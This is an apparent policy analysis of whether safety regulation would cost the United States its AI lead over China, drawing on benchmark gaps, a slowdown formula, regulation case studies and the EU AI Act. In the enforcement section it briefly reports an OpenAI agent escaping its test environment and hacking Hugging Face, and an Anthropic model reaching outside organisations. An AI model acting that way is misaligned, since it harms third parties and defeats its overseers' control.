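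Kimi K3.1 Pro's standing fell within days because Artificial Analysis changed how it scores models. In late October, Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported that the model had overtaken OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's main index. On October 27, Artificial Analysis replaced that index with one that gives 60 percent of the weight to tests that are private or have hidden answers. On the new index, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, GPT-6 Astra 57 and the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, 58. The gap between the best open-weight model and the leader grew from three points to 12, although the models themselves had not changed.

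Besides the change in secrecy, the new index gives much more weight to practical tasks that take many steps, as 杨 (2026) points out in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*. Chinese models don't do badly on every private test. On one that measures whether a project's maintainers would accept a model's code, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28 percent, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 25.7. Yet DeepSeek's model scored only 32 on the whole index, against Argon's 50.

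Popularity rankings differ from the other measurements. On July 18, 2026, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) said that Kimi K3 had "all but erased" the American lead. It based this on the model's ranking for building web pages on Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers. Five days later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) described Kimi K3 as well short of the frontier. Kimi K3 was given 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and did not take full control through any of them, while the best models succeeded on 20 on average.

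*AI大模型周榜* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that no Chinese model was in the top 20 of Arena's overall list in the third week of November. Kimi K3 was 22nd with 1,488 points, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max was 26th, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 29th, below its predecessor. The leader, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, had 1,527 points. On Arena's scale, that 39-point lead means voters would prefer Gemini's answer to Kimi K3's about 56 percent of the time. These votes are a poor guide to the most a model can do, since Claude Fable 5.2 had the same score as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released nine months earlier.

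Most of these estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, rather than Chinese models with American ones. The two comparisons usually give the same result because China's strongest models have mostly been open. But the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, is 177 days behind the frontier on Raschka's measure, so the lag depends on whether a firm publishes its weights as well as on its country. Bloomberg reported in November 2026 that Alibaba had launched Qwen4-Max without publishing its weights and claimed that it rivals Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. It entered Arena's list for multi-step tasks in 18th place. A strong closed Chinese model would make the national gap smaller than the gap measured with open-weight models.

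Unreleased American models, by contrast, could make the American lead larger than public models show. Raschka notes that labs may have reached these scores earlier in private. If American companies hold back finished models for two months longer than Chinese companies do, their lead in research is two months longer than their lead in public models. This hidden lead matters a good deal if AI is speeding up AI research, because a developer can use a model for research before selling it.

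None of these lag estimates accounts for price. UK AISI found that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost 28 cents on tasks that both could solve every time. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than a small American model of similar ability on five of seven tests, with costs ranging from 53 percent lower to 41 percent higher. For a country racing to get AI into its factories and offices, a cheap model that is six months old may be the better choice.

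The American models are more reliable. Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network once in ten attempts, while the two best American models managed it six and seven times. The commercial gap is also much wider than the gap in scores. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

The estimates from private tests and long tasks deserve more weight than the public indices in judging the objection that a rival would win, because it is harder to do well on those tests and tasks through practice. These estimates put the gap at roughly four to eight months. But CAISI's two general estimates predate Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro, so the upper end may be out of date, and a gap of three months remains possible.

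### What a slowdown would cost

Suppose a rule cuts American progress to a fraction *p* of its normal rate for *T* months. American developers then lose *T*(1 − *p*) months of progress. Suppose also that a share *k* of this loss passes to Chinese developers, who have less to learn from. The lead shrinks by

*T*(1 − *p*)(1 − *k*) months.

If American progress falls to three-quarters of its normal rate for a year, American developers lose three months of progress. The lead shrinks by all three months if *k* = 0, but by 1.5 months if *k* = 0.5, because Chinese developers then lose 1.5 months too. If the lead is 93 days, Raschka's figure, the first loss uses up nearly all of it and the second about half. If the lead is eight months, at least five months remain in either case.

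Rearranged, the formula gives the time until the lead is gone as *L*/((1 − *p*)(1 − *k*)), where *L* is the initial lead.

| Lead at the start | Progress at 75%, *k* = 0 | Progress at 75%, *k* = 0.5 | Full pause, *k* = 0 | Full pause, *k* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 12 months | 24 months | 3 months | 6 months |
| 5 months | 20 months | 40 months | 5 months | 10 months |
| 8 months | 32 months | 64 months | 8 months | 16 months |

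Few of the policies under discussion would slow progress by a quarter. A rule that slowed American developers by 2 percent would shorten the lead by about a week each year, even with *k* = 0, which is far less than the difference between the estimates. A full pause could eliminate the lead within months, but *L* and *k* are so uncertain that the lead could last anywhere from three months to 16.

Nobody has measured *k*, because the American frontier has not slowed for long enough to see what happens to Chinese progress. Indirect evidence suggests it is above zero. In spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that UK AISI had seen. If Chinese progress were independent of American progress, those jumps should have widened the gap, but by December it was broadly unchanged. Chinese developers may have learned from American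 ones, though both countries could also have drawn on the same public research. The policy researcher Lennart Heim told TIME that the gap would probably be bigger without distillation.

Gan's model of a foreign follower assumes a six-month lead that would last 12 months under a full American halt. These assumptions imply *k* = 0.5, which is a forecast rather than a measurement.

*k* also changes over time. For a follower that only copies, it starts at 0 and ends at 1, because the follower gains on a paused leader only temporarily. If China reacted to an American slowdown by speeding up, *k* could be negative.

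### How chips change the sum

The formula assumes that both countries normally advance at the same speed. If Chinese developers normally advanced at 90 percent of American speed, the lead would grow by 1.2 months a year. American developers could then slow by 10 percent indefinitely and keep their current lead, even with *k* = 0.

The supply of chips gives some reason to expect American models to improve faster. Epoch AI estimates that the United States has received 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 and China about 10 percent, and that in 2026 Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much as Nvidia. So far this advantage has not produced a steadily growing lead. One reason may be that American chips are divided among many companies. In *Why America Wins*, an older forecast, AI Futures Project expected a fivefold advantage in computing power to yield a lead of only three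 to six months for this reason, since a lead depends on how much computing power a single project has.

Selling chips to China can also reduce how much the United States can slow AI development without losing its lead. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that selling China three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make itself until at least 2028 or 2029. If such sales raised Chinese progress from 90 percent of American speed to 100 percent, the United States would lose 1.2 months of lead a year, as much as it would under a safety rule that slowed every American developer by a tenth.

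## What regulation did to national industries in earlier cases

Governments have often regulated industries that faced foreign competition. Those cases provide evidence about the first two steps of the objection, that a rule slows firms at home and that it slows the rival less. The most useful cases are natural experiments, in which a law applies to some firms but not to similar ones, so researchers can compare the two groups.

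### Air-quality rules and American factories

Economists have studied the US Clean Air Act more closely than almost any other regulation. Every year, the Environmental Protection Agency classes each county as meeting or failing the national standard for each of four pollutants. In a county that fails a standard, factories that emit that pollutant face strict rules and often have to install specified equipment. Similar factories in counties that meet the standard face much lighter rules, and factories that don't emit the pollutant face none.

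Greenstone, List and Syverson (2012), in *The Effects of Environmental Regulation on the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing*, used nearly 1.2 million factory records from 1972 to 1993 to measure how strict environmental rules affected productivity, the output a factory gets from given amounts of labour, machinery and materials. Productivity fell by 2.6 percent among polluting factories that stayed open. This probably understates the loss, because some factories raised their prices, which hid part of the lost output, and the worst-hit factories may have closed. Correcting for both gives a loss of 4.8 percent, or about $21 billion a year.

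Regulation can lower a factory's productivity because chimney filters count as machinery and compliance officers count as workers, but neither makes anything the factory can sell. If 5 percent of a factory's workers and machines are used only for compliance, the factory produces about 5 percent less with the same total. An AI developer that moved 5 percent of its staff and chips to mandatory safety tests would lose a similar share of its research effort. This supports step 1 of the objection, although the carbon monoxide rules seem to have raised productivity, especially at refineries.

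*The impacts of environmental regulations on competitiveness*, a research review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato (2017), reports that almost all of the loss came in the first year under strict rules. The rules acted more like a one-off delay than a lasting slowdown. Other studies in the review also suggest that the losses fade. Refineries around Los Angeles became less productive when local rules tightened, but after a few years they outperformed refineries elsewhere in the country. A study of 60,000 companies in 23 countries found that tighter rules had no permanent effect on productivity growth.

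### How much production moved abroad

Economists use the term "leakage" for the movement of a regulated activity to places without the rule. The pollution haven hypothesis is that countries with strict environmental rules will lose dirty industries to countries with lax ones in this way.

Greenstone (2002), in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity*, estimated that counties under strict rules lost about 590,000 jobs and $75 billion of output over 15 years, relative to other counties. The job estimate is imprecise, with a range from about 118,000 to more than a million, and it doesn't measure how many jobs went abroad. If a factory moves from a strict county to one with looser rules, the comparison counts the move twice, as a loss in the first county and a gain in the second. If every lost job had moved this way, the strict counties would have lost half the estimated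 number and the country would have lost none.

*U.S. Environmental Regulation and FDI* (Hanna 2006) followed American multinationals from 1966 to 1999 and found that when more of their American factories came under strict Clean Air Act rules, their output abroad rose by 9 percent and the assets they held there grew by 5.3 percent. The extra foreign assets equaled about 0.6 percent of the multinationals' domestic assets in polluting industries, and they did not go disproportionately to developing countries, where environmental law is usually weaker. Hanna treats these results as a lower bound because some firms could escape the rules by moving to a cleaner American county. A federal AI law would apply in every county, so it might push more activity abroad than the Clean Air Act did.

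The measured effect on trade is also small. Dechezleprêtre and Sato report that when the gap in energy prices between two countries widens by 10 percent, imports rise by 0.2 percent. Within New York State, by contrast, strict rules cut the number of factories relocating to a county by nearly 63 percent. A factory that moves to the next county can keep many of its workers, suppliers and customers. Averages across all industries therefore understate the effect on industries that can move easily.

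### Whether strict rules make firms more inventive

The economist Michael Porter argued in the 1990s that regulation can help the firms it binds. The weak version of his hypothesis is that well-designed rules lead firms to invent cleaner technology. The strong version is that these inventions more than cover the cost of complying.

The weak version of the Porter hypothesis, that environmental regulation spurs innovation, has good support. In one study that Dechezleprêtre and Sato review, the EU's carbon market raised low-carbon innovation at regulated companies by 30 percent relative to a control group. *Revisiting the Porter hypothesis*, which pooled 58 papers, also found that environmental regulation increased green innovation.

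The strong version is much more doubtful. *The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness* (Cohen and Tubb, 2018) combined more than 2,000 estimates from 103 publications. The most likely result was no statistically significant effect on productivity or competitiveness. Positive effects were more common for countries and regions than for single firms, which Cohen and Tubb consider consistent with the strong version. Dechezleprêtre and Sato conclude that evidence for the strong version is lacking, which seems the safer reading because most estimates are statistically indistinguishable from zero.

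In the car industry, innovation in electric, hybrid and hydrogen cars came almost entirely at the expense of work on combustion engines. If AI followed the same pattern, safety rules would produce better safety methods, partly by drawing researchers away from making models more capable. A government may want that, but it would not help the country stay ahead in capability. Porter also suggested that a country that regulates first gives its firms a head start once other countries adopt similar rules. Dechezleprêtre and Sato knew of no study testing whether that advantage lasts.

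### Europe's carbon charge on imports

European steelmakers need permits for the carbon they emit, while many of their foreign competitors pay little or nothing for theirs. For years the EU protected its producers by giving them free permits. A study of cement and steel from 2004 to 2012 found little evidence that carbon prices increased imports. This is only limited reassurance, because the free permits meant that producers were not paying the full carbon price.

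The EU is now replacing free permits with the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, a charge on the emissions behind imported goods. The charge came fully into force in January 2026. It covers steel, cement, aluminium, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen, according to Reuters' *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy* (2026). Once the free permits are gone, a foreign steel mill selling in Europe will face a carbon cost much like a European mill's. Dechezleprêtre and Sato point out that two competitors under identical rules have no competitiveness problem.

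In 2025, China sent the EU 11.2 million tonnes of goods covered by the EU's carbon border charge (CBAM). *A guide to the EU CBAM* (Neder, 2026) estimates that once the charge reaches its full level in 2034, it would cost €1.385 billion a year, or about €124 a tonne, if those goods were as carbon-intensive as the Chinese average. The end of free permits should also raise prices in Europe, so Chinese exporters would earn more per tonne and their net cost would be €935 million a year.

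Chinese exporters could avoid even that by sending Europe their cleanest products. Neder estimates that the bill would then fall to €303 million and exporters would come out €147 million ahead. The covered exports are only 0.8 percent of China's flat steel production, so a single low-carbon plant, with scrap added to its output, could supply almost all of them while China's other mills carried on as before.

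The same could happen with a safety rule for AI models. A Chinese developer could carefully test the one model it sells in the United States and skip the tests for models it builds for use at home. American developers would then compete on equal terms for American customers, but the rule would do little to slow Chinese research.

Neder's figures are projections, and there are few real results so far. Silva (2026), in *UK and EU carbon border rules reshape steel trade flows*, cites an adviser at the consultancy EY who says the charges are already changing where steel goes. This is one consultant's judgement, made before a full year of data was available. A bottleneck in verifying the emissions of Asian stainless steel exporters appeared sooner, and Shanghai Metals Market described it in July in *CBAM Costs Are Taking Effect, Verification Capacity Lags*. A rule that depends on inspections can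 delay foreign sellers as well as domestic ones.

Carbon border charges are spreading anyway. On December 1, 2026, EU governments and the European Parliament provisionally agreed to strengthen the EU's charge (Council of the EU, *Carbon border adjustment mechanism*, 2026). Britain has its own border charge and plans to exempt EU steel from it. The British steel industry complains that this exemption will start a year before the EU exempts British steel in return (Haas, *UK Steel urges government to reverse early CBAM exemption for EU steel*, 2026).

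### Europe's data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. It restricts what companies may do with personal data and applies to any company handling the data of EU residents, wherever it is based. Fines can reach €20 million or 4 percent of annual revenue, whichever is larger.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. It found that about a third of the available apps left when the GDPR took effect and that the number of new apps fell by 47 percent. Using a model of the app market, it estimated that the lower rate of entry would eventually reduce the benefit consumers get from apps by 32 percent. In its survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had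 decided not to launch one.

Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that the study had largely measured a clean-up by Google. In December 2017, Google announced that apps would have to meet newer technical standards, and it removed many that did not. More than 116,000 apps disappeared in one day, over a month before the law took effect. Apple's store, where the same law applied, had no similar drop. The survey answers suggest that the law drove out some apps, but the estimate of a third is probably far too high.

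American and Chinese apps with European users had to follow the same law, so even a large loss of apps would not show that Europe had fallen behind. Research on investment bears more directly on the objection that regulation lets rivals win. Jia and colleagues (2021) found that venture investment in European technology start-ups fell relative to investment in American ones. Johnson and colleagues (2020) found that websites dropped some of their outside technology suppliers and that the market for those services became more concentrated, though Janßen and colleagues note that the fall in suppliers was temporary.

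A law that binds all companies could hurt European start-ups more than foreign ones, likely in part because European start-ups depend more on European customers. Suppose, using invented figures, that a rule costs companies 5 percent of their revenue in the regulated market. A company that earns 80 percent of its revenue there would lose 4 percent of its total revenue, while one that earns 10 percent there would lose 0.5 percent.

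### Medicines, where every seller needs the same approval

The Food and Drug Administration must approve a new medicine before anyone can sell it in the United States. A Swiss or Chinese company must supply the same kind of evidence as an American one. In 1962, Congress began requiring proof that a drug works, in addition to proof that it is safe. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) compared the United States with Britain and found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell in both countries, but further in the United States.

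Drug approval slowed American innovation, even though foreign companies faced the same test. American drugmakers still remained among the largest in the world, and foreign ones still seek American approval because the market is so valuable. An industry can therefore stay strong under strict licensing, but we can't tell how much stronger this one would have been without it, because the rule covered every seller and left no group for comparison.

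David Sacks opposes licensing AI, which he calls a "DMV for AI" after the American offices that license drivers. He expects models to wait in long queues for approval while China adopts no such constraint. The journalist Jeremy Kahn replies in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (2026) that regulated industries often thrive, and that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. But those restaurants don't compete with ones in Shanghai, so the example is weak evidence about foreign rivals. Kahn also points out that the United States won the Cold War with fairly strict rules on making and moving nuclear material, which is a closer comparison. Experience with medicines suggests that Sacks is partly right about the queue. Every company that wants to sell a medicine in America has to wait for approval, but a foreign company can keep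 developing and selling at home in the meantime.

### How far AI resembles these industries

The results seem to have depended on whether foreign competitors faced the same rule, how easily firms could avoid it by moving or selling elsewhere, and how much they relied on the regulated market.

| Case | Did the rule cover foreign competitors? | Ways around it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| US air-quality rules | No | Moving a factory, at high cost | Productivity down 4.8%, foreign assets of regulated multinationals up 5.3% |
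| EU carbon charge | Yes, for goods sold in the EU | Sending Europe only the cleanest goods | Projected to range from a net cost of €935 million a year for Chinese exporters to a gain of €147 million |
| EU data protection law | Yes, for users in the EU | Growing in other markets first | Fewer apps, by a disputed amount, and less investment in European start-ups |
| US approval of medicines | Yes, for sales in the US | Selling in other countries first | New drugs per research dollar fell further than in Britain |

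The small amount of leakage in steel is less reassuring for AI, because software crosses borders easily and a customer can switch to a Chinese model in an afternoon. Training a frontier model is much harder to move, because it needs large data centres, a great deal of electricity and advanced chips, most of which are in the United States. An American rule is therefore more likely to push customers to foreign models than to push developers abroad. GDPR shows that a law can cover foreign companies that serve local customers. By April 2022, European authorities had imposed more than €1.6 billion in fines under it, including €225 million on WhatsApp. This approach works less well for open-weight models, since a developer that gives its model away may have no local revenue to lose.

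State subsidies are another difference, though only a partial one. A subsidised Chinese developer can charge less than an American competitor that is paying for safety tests, and applying the same rules to both wouldn't change that. But the subsidy helps the Chinese developer whether or not Congress passes a safety rule, so the rule causes only the additional disadvantage. Governments can also offset the cost of a rule, as the EU did with free permits. The American government could pay for safety tests or supply the computing power for them. Money would help less if the shortage were of qualified testers, as seems to be the case with the carbon charge.

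The analogy is weakest on timing. The Los Angeles refineries took a few years to recover, and an American AI lead of four to eight months could be gone by then. But the same percentage loss sets a firm back less in a fast-moving industry. A one-off loss of 4.8 percent sets it back about two and a half years if productivity grows by 2 percent a year, but 26 days if capability doubles every year. A rule that kept research 4.8 percent slower would be more serious, because it would take about two and a half weeks off the lead every year if Chinese developers did not slow at all. Such losses look manageable unless Brose is right that recursive self-improvement makes even a brief loss of the lead permanent, which cannot be settled from the steel and medicines cases.

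Governments usually reduce the first-year cost by giving firms time to prepare. The carbon charge rises gradually until 2034, and GDPR took effect two years after the EU passed it. An AI law with two years' notice would apply to models several generations newer than those it was written for. Notice may make little difference anyway, since app developers' online discussion of GDPR peaked only in the quarter when it took effect.

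## The record of safety rules that bind every firm selling into a market

The EU's AI Act is the main working example of a market-access rule for frontier AI. Like the carbon charge and American drug approval, it applies according to where a product is sold rather than where the seller is based, so American and Chinese developers selling in Europe have the same duties.

### Who the AI Act covers

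The EU AI Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union" (*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act as amended in July 2026). This includes models given away in the course of business, so a Chinese developer that releases its model there for free on those terms is still covered.

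The Commission's guidelines define a general-purpose model as one that can generate language and took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) to train, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. Providers of these models must keep technical documentation for regulators, give usable information to businesses that build on the models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

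Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold. It must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The provider can argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it that is just as capable.

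A foreign provider must also appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it offers a model there. The representative checks that the documentation exists, keeps it for ten years and gives it to the regulator on request. If the representative has reason to think that the provider is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the regulator why. The regulator therefore has somebody in the EU to question, although the fines fall on the provider.

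Open-weight models get lighter treatment if their licence lets anyone use, change and share them, but they lose it if they present systemic risk.

| Type of model | Technical documentation | Copyright policy and training summary | Representative, if the provider is foreign | Risk tests and incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, no systemic risk | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Open-weight, no systemic risk | No | Yes | No | No |
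| Any model with systemic risk | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The threshold therefore matters a great deal for Chinese developers. Training compute is commonly estimated as 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or part of one) and *D* is the number of tokens in its training data. DeepSeek reported 37 billion parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for V3, the model underneath DeepSeek-R1, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. Later rounds of training also count, but for R1 they were small. So for R1, which alarmed Washington in January 2025, DeepSeek would have to do little more under the European rules than adopt a copyright policy and publish a training summary, unless the Commission singled the model out. Newer Chinese models have probably used more compute, but a threshold based on compute will always favour developers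 who need less of it to build an equally capable model.

New Chinese licences could reduce what the exemption covers. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), working with the House's select committee on China, found that these licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Licences with that condition probably aren't free enough to qualify for the exemption.

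Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage exceeds €15 million only when turnover is above €500 million, so a developer that gives its models away and earns little risks a fine of €15 million at most. Even that would be difficult to collect from a company with no assets in Europe. The Commission can also restrict the sale of a model or have the model withdrawn or recalled.

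These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began on August 2, 2026. According to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until 2027 to comply. This later deadline covers the original DeepSeek-R1. The July 2026 amendments postponed the Act's rules on AI in high-risk uses such as hiring to December 2027 and August 2028, but as the law firm Steptoe points out, they left the duties for general-purpose models in place.

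### Who signed the code of practice

The Act states its duties in general terms, and a code of practice gives the details in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing the code is voluntary. A company that doesn't sign must still meet the duties and show by other means that it does, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

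Kroet (2025) reported 26 early signatories in August 2025, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM. By September 2026 the Commission's list had 21 names, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Meta had refused to sign any of the code in July 2025. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said then that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

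Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot were not on the list, but neither was Meta, so their absence does not mean they were breaking the law. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a Chinese developer has appointed a representative, because the Act lets the regulator request a copy of the appointment but does not require anyone to publish it. The training summary is the one document that every provider must publish, including open-weight developers, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms. It is therefore the easiest test of whether a Chinese company takes the Act seriously.

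The signatures are better evidence about American companies, because the leading frontier firms accepted a foreign regulator's safety code while competing hard with one another. Signing may have required little of them, since most already published safety policies.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can now demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing, order changes and impose fines, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains. It began with formal requests for information, the first of which Mätzler dates to August 24 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm, which represents model providers, reads the requests as a sign that the Office expects foreign companies to have appointed a representative already.

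*EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies received requests. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) describes two sets of questions, one on the safety of the most advanced models and the other on copyright and transparency. The second set went especially to companies that had stayed away from the Office's voluntary talks or had published no training summary. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world, but she named no companies.

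Both recipients that the press has identified are American. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. During the summer, an OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reported that both companies had volunteered documents, which the Office found insufficient. It makes sense to start with the companies whose agents broke into other people's computers, but a rule that applies to every firm can still place the greatest burden on firms that respond to regulators.

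Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers doubt the Act covers these incidents at all. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing "in real world conditions". The Commission might invoke that exception because the agents reached real companies. That seems a stretch, since the Act uses the phrase for trials of a system's intended purpose, and nobody intended the agents to break in.

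Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, went further, saying in September that the Act was "fully enforced" and that Brussels could in extreme cases "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Office has few people to enforce it. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), about one for each company that received a letter. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation of at least 160 supervisors by 2030. Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post, the Chinese business outlet Yicai reports.

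### Italy's order against DeepSeek

The clearest test of a European rule against a Chinese developer came under data protection law. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected and where it stored them. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On January 30, the authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. DeepSeek's app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. The order did not affect the model's weights, which any Italian company could still download and run.

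DeepSeek later dropped its position that Italian regulators had no authority over it. Italy's competition authority opened a separate case in June 2025 because DeepSeek gave users too little warning that its chatbot invents facts, and closed it in January 2026 after the company made binding commitments to improve the warnings. DeepSeek also made changes in South Korea, where downloads of its app stopped in February 2025. They resumed in April, after the company had changed its privacy policy and let users refuse some transfers of their data abroad.

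Regulators thus had leverage over a Chinese developer that wanted users, but they obtained only modest changes. A new warning label costs a developer almost nothing, and a company that would reword its privacy policy to get back into an app store might not delay a flagship model for three months of safety tests. Several other governments, including Australia's and Taiwan's, banned DeepSeek from official devices, which protects their own data but gives DeepSeek no reason to change.

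### Products that reached Europe late

Developers can also respond to a rule by staying away, and American ones have done so more visibly than Chinese ones.

| Product | Launch elsewhere | Launch in the EU | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Questions from the Irish data protection regulator |
| Meta AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | Dispute over training on users' posts |
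| Meta's Llama 3.2 vision models | September 2024 | Licence excluded EU companies and residents | Meta had called European regulation unpredictable |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | Apple cited EU competition rules for large platforms |

All four cases predate enforcement of the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and none arose from a safety test for frontier AI. Europeans got the products four to 18 months late, if they got them at all. Google and Meta kept training new models throughout, so the cases are poor evidence for step 1 of the objection. They suggest that a rule on sales mostly delays access for customers in that market.

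Most of these companies eventually came to Europe, which suggests the market was worth the trouble. The law professor Anu Bradford calls the resulting spread of European standards the Brussels effect. It is strongest when a company can't easily make one product for Europe and another for everyone else. Companies can easily show a cookie banner only to Europeans, but a frontier model costs so much to train that developers usually sell the same one everywhere. A test of the model itself therefore protects people outside Europe too, though filters and warnings added afterwards can differ by country. European rules also spread when other governments copy them. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, also requires large foreign AI companies to appoint a local representative.

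### Where equal treatment stops

A Chinese developer facing a market-access rule has several choices, and the rule affects its research differently under each.

| Choice | What the rule reaches | Effect on the developer's research |
|---|---|---|
| Sell its main model in the market | The same model that it sells at home | Similar to the effect on American firms |
| Make a separate version for export | The export version | Small |
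| Leave the market | Nothing | None directly, though it loses the revenue |
| Publish the weights and sell nothing | The release on paper, and hosts and business users in practice | Small |

Only the first choice gives full equality, and nothing obliges a Chinese firm to make it. The House committee notes that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. If it did, European and American regulators would never review those models. The AI Act also excludes systems used only for defence or national security, and no foreign sales rule could govern what the Chinese army runs on its own computers.

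Step 2 of the objection therefore mostly holds, because the rule will usually slow Chinese research less than its equal wording suggests. But step 1 is weaker for the same reason. If the rule applies only when a company sells a model, American developers can also continue their research while they wait for permission to sell.

Suppose a law requires a month of tests before any sale, and the developer spends that month working on its next model. The best model inside the American lab is as capable as it would be without the law, so *h*, the home firms' loss of progress, is close to zero. Chinese developers who learn from released American models see each one a month later, so their loss, *r*, is between zero and a month. The lead, *L* − (*h* − *r*), therefore stays the same or grows slightly. The lead that customers see could shrink by a month, because American models would reach the public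 later. Lost sales would also reduce the revenue that pays for computing power, but neither effect is like pausing research for a month.

A safety rule that applies only to sales helps preserve the national lead, but it doesn't cover internal deployment, meaning a developer's own use of a model before or without selling it. The OpenAI agent that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test, so such a rule might not have covered the attack. A developer that uses its best model to build the next one could also postpone the sale, and the duties that come with it, indefinitely. Extending the rule to internal use would close that gap but create the disadvantage that the objection warns about, since nobody could extend it to laboratories in Beijing.

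### Controlling models that anyone can download

Open-weight models are the hardest case because a company can use one without a sale to regulate. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen in customer support, including an assistant that handles roughly 80,000 exchanges a day. Neither Airbnb nor the food delivery company DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). The company behind the coding tool Cursor built its own Composer 2 model on a version of Moonshot's Kimi, so its customers were using a Chinese model under an American name.

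The House committee compares this to Huawei's telephone equipment, which Congress eventually spent $5 billion to "rip and replace". It considers models harder to find than a radio on a mast, because a company can download a model once, alter it, rename it and put it inside other products. Anyone with a few thousand dollars of computing power can also remove the safeguards from a publicly available model. Even if a model passes a safety test because it refuses to help with cyberattacks, a criminal's copy may still help with them.

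Regulators can reach ordinary business use of AI models through the cloud providers that host them. Large models need expensive hardware, so many businesses rent access from these providers. Airbnb told Reuters that it runs its Chinese models only through approved US-based providers (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, 2026). Microsoft and Amazon both offered DeepSeek-R1 on their clouds within two weeks of its release. A law could forbid hosts to offer any model above a certain level of capability, whoever made it, until it had passed a test. A think tank report, CNAS (2026), proposes a softer version, in which the federal government would issue guidance on security tests for cloud companies that host models from untrusted developers. It also recommends that the Commerce Department publish a risk assessment of each advanced Chinese model within 72 hours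 of release.

App stores offer similar control over consumer products, as the Italian and Korean cases showed. In June 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google as illegal content, which obliged them to decide whether to remove it. This process did not require DeepSeek's cooperation.

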